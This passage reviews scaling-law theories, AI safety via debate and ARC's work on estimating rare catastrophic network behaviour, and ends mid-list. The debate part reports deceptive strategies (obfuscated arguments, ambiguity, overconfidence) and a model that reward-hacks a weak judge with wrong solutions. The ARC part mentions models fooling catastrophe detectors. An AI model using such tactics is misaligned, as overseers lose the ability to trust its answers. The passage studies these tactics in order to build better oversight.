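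Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In models shaped like Hoffmann's, a network with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million embedding parameters, while one with 1 billion others has only about 47 million. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's fitted formula, removed the embeddings, simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

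Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found nearly the same result with networks of only two layers. The counting error is therefore well established, though how much of the gap it accounts for is less certain. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the other factors may matter more in deeper networks.

### Errors in the correction

Hoffmann's fits also had faults. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and used them to repeat the third method. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's group had trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The new fit raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51 and lowered the ratio to about 20.

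Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake. The paper had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The group had noticed that their third method favoured smaller models than the other two, but attributed this to a slight curvature in the data.

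The parabola method has a different weakness. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on noise-free losses generated from a known formula. When α and β differ, the curve is not quite a parabola, so the fitted minimum lies slightly to one side of the true one. With well-centred data, this shifts the estimated best model size by a constant factor but leaves the exponent correct. Real experiments have further problems, such as model sizes that are not centred on the best one. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the method overestimates the best amount of training text by about 60%, which would waste 6.5% of the computation, or about $1.4 million.

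None of these corrections overturned the advice to scale models and text together.

### Four explanations

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without a theory it is hard to know when to trust a scaling law. They hoped someone would derive the laws from more basic principles, as physicists derived the behaviour of gases from the motion of molecules.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network with *N* parameters divides the space of inputs into about *N* regions and fits a simple function in each. If the data vary in *d* independent directions, the width of a region shrinks like *N*^(−1/*d*). A straight-line fit has an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss grows with the square of that error, so the loss falls like *N*^(−4/*d*). Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the number of training examples. Researchers can test the theory if they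 can measure *d* separately.

In 2022, Alexander Maloney and colleagues solved a model whose hidden features are random and fixed, as in the kernel regime. Suppose the variance of the data in its *i*th most important direction falls like *i*^−(1+α). A model with *N* features captures roughly the first *N* directions, and the variance in the remaining ones adds up to about *N*^−α. The loss should stop falling where the data's power law ends. In 2024, Blake Bordelon and colleagues added training time, with an exponent that can differ from the one for model size, and Elliot Paquette and colleagues worked out several regimes with different rules for dividing compute. Some of the mathematics comes from spin glasses. *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions* (Bordelon, 2026) explains a technique that follows the system through time, which avoids letting the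 number of replicas shrink to zero.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the *k*th skill is needed with frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+α), a network with room for *n* skills has a remaining loss of about *n*^−α. Each skill should appear rather suddenly, and the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small drops. In the simplest version, the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its size *N*, so the exponent for model size is α. A network also has to see a certain number of examples of a skill to learn it, which makes the exponent for data α/(1 + α).

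The data exponent should then always be smaller than the size exponent. Theorists, including Michaud's group, had used Hoffmann's published estimates. That fit gave a size exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value was 0.28. With Besiroglu's corrected fit, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The faulty fit therefore made this version of the theory look better than it should have.

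Yizhou Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that a language model represents far more features than its layers have units, so the features must overlap, which is called superposition. In a layer of width *m*, random feature directions have a squared overlap of about 1/*m*. If this interference dominates the loss, the loss should be inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of feature frequencies. When developers enlarge a network without changing its shape, the number of parameters grows like the cube of the width, so the loss should be inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, a scaling exponent of 1/3.

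### How much a matching curve proves

Besiroglu's estimate for that exponent is 0.35 ± 0.02, which is consistent with the 1/3 predicted by the superposition theory. But other theories can also give 1/3. The data dimension theory does if *d* is 12, and the random features theory does if the variance falls like *i*^(−4/3). The skills theory does if the frequencies fall like *k*^(−4/3), but it then has trouble explaining the exponent for data.

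If someone initially gives each of the four theories a probability of 25%, observing a power law leaves those probabilities unchanged, because all four predict one. The observation counts only against theories that predict some other curve.

The value of the exponent can help distinguish between the theories if one of them predicts it in advance. If a theory predicts 1/3 and is correct, the measurement should fall within one standard error of 1/3 about 68% of the time. Under a rival theory that allows any exponent from 0 to 1, it would fall there about 4% of the time, so a match favours the more specific theory by about 17 to 1. This ratio overstates the case for superposition, because Liu's group proposed it when the published exponents were already well known, and a theorist who knows the answer can keep trying assumptions until they produce it.

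The measured exponents are also less certain than their error bars indicate. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, which comes from a formula with no irreducible loss, would require a data dimension of about 53 instead of 12. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted six published language models and found that leaving out the irreducible loss nearly halved the exponent. They also reanalysed Hoffmann's data with a separate curve for each model size. The exponent for data varied mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and the separate curves fitted much better than the single formula, partly because they have more adjustable numbers. A theory that reproduces the formula's exponents exactly may therefore explain only a convenient summary of the data.

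Simon and colleagues concluded that no theory could yet reliably predict the exponents of realistic networks in advance.

### Changing the data

The random-feature and discrete-skills theories both attribute the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training small networks on data with no power law. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, generated sequences by walking along the links at random, and trained the networks to predict the next point.

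The loss still followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted much worse. A program that counted how often one point followed another would have an exponent of 1 for data, so the network's errors shrank more slowly with added data than those of a simple method. Power-law scaling therefore does not require a power law in the data, but the scaling laws of real language models could have a different cause from the one at work here.

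The group then moved from artificial data towards natural language. Their simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. For the intermediate cases, they trained small language models and used their output as new training data.

| Training data | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer language model | 0.55 |
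| Text from a two-layer language model | 0.50 |
| Natural language | about 0.5 |

These networks all used maximal update parameterisation, the feature-learning scheme of Yang and Hu. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout, so a theory has to explain why simpler text changes this exponent very little but changes the other a great deal.

With the standard scheme, the exponent for model size on natural language was about 0.35 instead of 0.5. Hestness and colleagues had found that better architectures and optimisers do not change the exponent, and many theories assume that the data alone determine it. The new result is preliminary and comes from small networks, but if it also holds for large ones, those theories are incomplete.

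### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closest to an advance prediction. They derived the exponent for data from two properties of a text:

1. The correlation between tokens *n* places apart falls like *n*^−β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the loss formula.)
2. In a training text of *P* tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√*P*. A network can detect real ones only out to the distance where the two are equal, which grows like *P*^(1/(2β)).
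3. Each additional token of context makes the next token easier to predict. With *n* tokens of context, the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls like *n*^−γ.
4. If the network quickly learns to use everything within the detectable distance, its avoidable loss falls like *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

The last step depends on an assumption that the group expects to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. They measured β and γ in TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

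| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and remove 35% of the avoidable loss. The group trained language models on different amounts of each text. Over most of the range, the measured exponents matched the predictions within the uncertainties.

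A stricter test used separate learning curves for predictions from different lengths of context. The theory gives the shift for each curve that should make them all coincide, and they nearly did. For most models, the match became visibly worse when the group used values of β or γ well outside the measured ranges. The group could not explain why one type of network matched better with a lower β than the measured one.

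The prediction relies on trained networks as well as the text. There are far too many possible contexts to count, so the group estimated γ from how the networks' loss varies with context length. This is partly circular, but the estimate did not use how loss varies with the amount of training text, and different architectures gave consistent values of γ.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) is more deductive. It starts from the pattern of word frequencies and derives the growth of vocabulary, then the growth of a text's total unpredictability, and finally the scaling law, stating its assumptions at each step. Cagnetta and colleagues consider this construction highly stylised. Their own theory starts from a version of the unpredictability law that they measure instead of deriving, so it has fewer steps that could fail to describe real text.

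Their experiments reached usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory predicts that a model's curve will depart from the power law when the usable distance approaches the model's maximum context length. In WikiText, the correlations also fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so if the theory is right, the scaling exponent should change once there is enough training text to make those longer distances usable. The theories based on data dimension or superposition give no reason to expect a change at that point.

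## AI safety via debate: complexity proofs revised after experiments with people

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. It began in 2018 with a theorem about ideal debaters, whereas the theorists in the earlier sections could usually compare their formulas with existing systems. In 2020, trials with human debaters showed that one of the theorem's assumptions mattered a great deal, and theorists have since proved new theorems that don't need it. Other researchers have tested debate with people and language models, but mostly in simpler forms than the theorems cover.

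### The debate game

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, which stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for such cases. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and both systems are trained to win.

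In an example debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches and temperatures, but the debaters pursue only the point they dispute. The proposal to use debate for AI safety rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regarded as a question for experiments.

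### Why one disputed step is enough

The theorem in "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one debater may show the judge a solution, the judge can settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. Each further reply lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of statements may also grow polynomially, and both debaters play optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

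The proof relies on the textbook result that one can rewrite any PSPACE problem as the question "is there a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a second statement, and so on, such that the judge accepts?" Optimal debaters answer that question by taking turns making the statements and replies.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob disputes the 5. After at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, which Alice must claim is prime. The judge checks it and finds that 91 is 7 × 13.

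If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong, so a false claim about the whole range leads to a false claim about one number. The judge therefore doesn't have to count the primes. With numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate needs only about 1,000 splits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later calculated that the judge needs to read only about 23 bits of a debate if a circuit with a million logic gates can compute the answer.

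Bob, however, needs the correct counts to know which half of the range is wrong. For 1,000-digit numbers, no known method could produce them in a feasible time. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy, not a forecast of what trained systems could do.

### Six pixels

The researchers also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six of its non-blank pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit and a liar named a false one. They took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge chose between the two digits. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers gave the liar the win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels instead of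 six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Part of this gain came from giving the judge two digits to choose from instead of ten. In a harder version, the judge could pick any digit and every mistake counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy with six pixels was then 74.4%, a fairer figure to compare with 59.4%.

The players could not lie about a pixel's value, and they chose their moves using a computer search with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore tested whether an honest choice of evidence beats a misleading one, not whether debaters can break a long argument into parts.

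### Trials with human debaters

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy, designed for AI debaters, is to save a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent can question the copy, which has no access to the later debate.

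Another problem was overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a logarithmic score, under which exaggerating loses points on average, because it gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false.

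The researchers found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with an error that neither debater can locate. To construct one, a debater defending a doubtful answer picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied.

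A small example shows how this defeats the theorem. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know it is not prime. Alice still claims that it is, because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false. The theorem assumes that Bob can factor the number, but here he can't, so he doesn't know which claim to challenge. If Alice halves the range 20 times, there are about a million small ranges, and one of them contains the factor. Bob can only guess which, so he finds it in about one debate in a million.

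The judge cannot tell whether an argument is correct from Bob's failure to find an error, because a dishonest Bob would also fail to find one in a long and correct argument. In both cases he says that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is right. Barnes and Christiano admitted that a judge might learn to recognise the factoring trick, but they saw no such warning signs in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out.

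The theorem was still correct, but Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that it did not account for debaters' limited computing power. The trials showed that dishonest debaters could often exploit this gap in ways that looked like honest debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify.

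### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accepted that restriction and proved what debate can do within it. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find any error by going through the steps in order, so his work grows roughly in proportion to the argument's length. He wins even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

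People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the group also proved a version for uncertain judgements. It limits how errors build up by requiring that, if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point in every human judgement, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements needed then grows like *K*². To check a disputed step, the published protocol needs 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100 judgements, which is about 20 million even when *K* is 1. The theorem guarantees only how this number grows, so a practical version would need much smaller constants.

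Writing out the argument is a bigger obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own computation may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. For example, an AI system that writes code would have to document how and why every piece of its code works before anyone raised an objection. The original proposal was attractive because debaters could explore one path through an enormous argument without anyone writing out the whole argument.

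### Betting on the claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to exploring one path, but Bob no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice answers the question and splits her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
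4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until the human judge decides the last one.

Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error if she is right about its direction. She also earns a reward in each round where his new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier ones.

In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the range into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will usually pick a true claim, for which Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. Obfuscation therefore gains her very little.

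But Bob could also use small doubts against an honest argument, so the protocol needs a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed from its correct value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 support it, one error can overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. A mathematical proof with 99 necessary steps has a ρ of 99.

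An honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every claim in it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/256. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, a good Bob can limit her average reward to about 80% of that amount, so she earns more by answering more questions correctly. Bob can do this even if her arguments are unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

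The proof leaves two practical gaps. First, Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten claims, and it makes the computation infeasible for 99 studies. Second, the proof constructs Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training would find one.

The first preprint also had an error in its main theorem, because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors. With Brown-Cohen, they then designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let Bob either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one of her claims at random, with probabilities the protocol prescribes.

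Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, when most do not. At least 17 of her 66 claims must then be false, so a randomly chosen one is false at least 26% of the time. If proving each claim involves a similar split, and the debate goes three levels deep, Bob catches her in about 1.7% of debates. Over 200 debates, he has about a 97% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, bottom-level claims. If she instead says that 50 of the 99 support the drug, Bob wins by objecting that a single wrong claim would overturn the majority.

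| Protocol | Computing power of the honest side | Condition on Alice's argument | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | unlimited | none | every question |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | enough to check every step | she can write it out in full | every question |
| Prover–estimator (2025) | somewhat more than the dishonest side | stable, and she knows the answer to each claim | average over questions |
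| Sensitivity objections (2026) | enough for about ρᵈ debates | stable, and she knows the answer to each claim | every question |

A guarantee for every question matters because UK AISI worries that an advanced system could choose where to make its few permitted errors. The 2025 paper had left open whether stability was necessary. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. On any given problem, finding a false claim takes on the order of ρᵈ such questions. To verify more sensitive arguments, theorists will have to assume something about how human judgement works.

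### Do debates help judges?

Meanwhile, other researchers tested whether hearing a debate makes a judge more accurate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about it. Their arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges did about as well with the arguments as without them.

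*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments that followed. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could see a text the judge could not. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text the same year, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

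As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, this suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from quoting evidence the judge lacked. The theorems are about checking an argument, so experiments in which the judge can see the whole problem are more relevant to them. Elasky and colleagues ran such an experiment with programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score improved over consultancy. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

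| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairs of models. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, but in the 2018 theorem the judge's power comes from a long exchange, and a single reply adds only one step. The result supports the claim that showing a judge one good criticism helps, which is much weaker than the theorem's claim.

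Carro and colleagues tested human judges, with 507 participants across five experiments. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%, while consultancy left it about the same. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

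### Training with debate

The original proposal was to train systems by debate, so the benefits might appear only after training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides some evidence for this. Judges were more accurate with models trained to debate than with models trained as consultants. This was true even in a one-turn format where the two tests were identical, so the difference must have come from the training.

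In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When it was also trained to critique its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

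This worked only after the group limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Attacking a correct solution was then easier than defending it, which contradicts the claim the original proposal depends on. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a rebuttal made up for this, so longer exchanges may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues found in testing.

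### A first test of the prover–estimator protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with the prover–estimator protocol. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. Bob's estimates did not steadily improve, and his accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%. Alice's reward stayed negative or close to zero, and her claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

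Guan and Hou attribute this result to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn, and do not regard it as a refutation. The proof allows for such a mismatch because it does not show how to find a good Bob. But Alice also failed to produce sensible arguments, so the theorem's conditions did not hold. Small models and short training runs could also explain that. Guan and Hou trained Bob directly on the stronger model's verdicts about individual claims, which is more help than the protocol gives him, and he still learned little. They did not measure obfuscation.

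None of these experiments tests the later theorems' new claim that honest debaters can win when nobody can locate the error. A direct test would use arguments with a known ρ and a deliberately hidden error. For example, if the conclusion is false, ρ = 4 and there are two levels, the 2026 protocol should catch Alice in at least 1/16 of debates. Researchers could compare the measured rate with this bound, then increase ρ or the number of levels.

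All the theorems assume that the judge's answers are reliable enough at the final step, and the existing experiments do bear on that assumption. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic can win by exploiting a judge's preference for long texts, and many of Carro's judges were still wrong after a debate. But those judges assessed whole debates, and they might do better if they had to judge only a single small claim, as in the theorems.

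### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI outlined one for a system trained by debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument needs debate to provide a trustworthy reward. It also makes assumptions about whether training converges, whether the models explore enough strategies, and whether obfuscated arguments remain a problem. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The sketch helped them choose research problems for the institute's alignment agenda.

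The prover–estimator paper lists two further gaps. People may make systematic errors, which a debater could learn to exploit, and debaters might hide information in their choice of claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after developing it.

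## The Alignment Research Center: predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) three years after helping to propose debate. Its researchers want to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will do something, including things too rare to turn up in testing. For several years they worked on this mostly on paper. In 2025 they set themselves a testable target of being at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. They have since proved that they can meet this target for wide networks with random weights, and a public contest in 2026 helped to show where their method stops working. They can't yet meet it for trained networks in general, which are the ones that matter for safety.

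### Behaviour too rare to observe

If a model does something catastrophic on one in a billion requests, a developer who tests it on a million random requests has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but users may send it a billion requests. Tests that tempt the model to misbehave may not help either. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, says a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for them.

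The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how a developer might use better estimates. The developer builds a catastrophe detector, a second system that reads the model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability of a catastrophe. One process searches for kinds of input that raise this average, while training changes the model to lower it. If catastrophes are rare, estimating the average by sampling is far too slow.

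Knowing how the systems work can make it much faster to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and someone who understands the model can tell that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, but about 3 million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate chances. If the conditions tend to occur together, multiplying their chances could give an answer that is too low by a factor of up to a trillion, so the method requires knowing when they are independent. A clever model might also fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

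### Presuming independence

In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a general approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. An estimator treats quantities as independent until there is a reason not to, and then corrects its answer. They called this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a new consideration.

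Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. If *p* and *p* + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 twin pairs below one million. But when *p* is odd, *p* + 2 is odd too, which makes twin primes more common. When *p* is not a multiple of 3, *p* + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which makes them less common. Correcting for all such divisibility effects raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true count is 8,169.

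Christiano and his co-authors wanted an algorithm that could do this for any computation. They left that as an open problem but described some partial methods.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton later tested two ways of estimating rare events on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They estimated the probability that a model would rank a particular token first, using tokens that it ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to expect even one occurrence. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. The other method, which is closer to a heuristic argument, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates into its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance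 sampling did best. That was a poor result for the kind of method ARC prefers, though importance sampling can only work if the search finds an input that produces the token.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers had mostly judged their ideas by looking for counterexamples, and had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. Sampling provides one. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives a mean squared error of ε² times the output's variance. With 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.01.

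The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator can always do as well by other means. Let a network with parameters θ take two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε:

1. The estimator takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
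2. It estimates the network's mean output over *x* for a given *c*. Averaged over random choices of *c*, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output over *x*.
3. It is mechanistic.

The explanation π is a formal description of the network's structure, and people may find it as unreadable as the weights. The context is included because otherwise π could simply contain the mean output, and the estimator could copy it.

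ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its estimate from the network's structure, without relying on the tested inputs being typical. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. If there is no explanation for those results, the estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler would return 1. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist.

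An explanation may exist but be impossible to find. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm monitors the training and builds the explanation, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If that multiple is 1, explaining a model doubles the total time needed to produce it.

A proof or an experiment can show whether a proposed estimator matches sampling for any particular kind of network. The general principle is much harder to refute, because a better estimator may still exist when one fails, and researchers could disagree about which methods count as mechanistic.

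### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation, one of the partial methods from 2022, became ARC's main tool for random networks. It tracks the statistics of a network's internal values from layer to layer without running the network on any input. It takes the weights as given and treats only the inputs as random, whereas infinite-width theory usually averages over random weights.

The units here apply a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. If a unit's sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. The mean square is σ²/2, so the variance is about 0.341σ². These formulas are exact, but the calculation gets harder in the next layer, where each unit adds up values that no longer follow bell curves and may depend on each other.

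A toy model shows the difficulty. A single input *x* with standard deviation 1 feeds two units, *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(−*x*). In the next layer, one unit computes ReLU(*a* − *b*) and another computes ReLU(*a* + *b*). At most one of *a* and *b* is positive for any input, so *a* − *b* is *x* and *a* + *b* is the absolute value of *x*. This makes the exact means easy to find, and the table compares them with estimates that carry more and more statistics forward.

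| Statistics carried forward | Mean of ReLU(*a* − *b*) | Mean of ReLU(*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 | 0.871 |
| Also the covariance of *a* and *b* | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| Also third-order statistics | 0.399 | 0.802 |
| Exact value | 0.399 | 0.798 |

The first row is calculated as if *a* and *b* were independent. Their covariance is actually −0.159, which raises the variance of *a* − *b* from 0.68 to 1 and lowers that of *a* + *b* from 0.68 to 0.36. Correcting for this makes the first estimate exact. The second is still too high because *a* + *b* is never negative, while a bell curve with the same mean and variance has a negative tail, which the ReLU would turn into zeros. A third-order correction for the lopsidedness of *a* + *b* removes most of the remaining error.

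The statistics in the table are the first three orders of cumulants. The first order is the mean and the second is the covariance, and all higher orders are zero for a bell curve. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which has mean 0, variance 1 and no higher cumulants.
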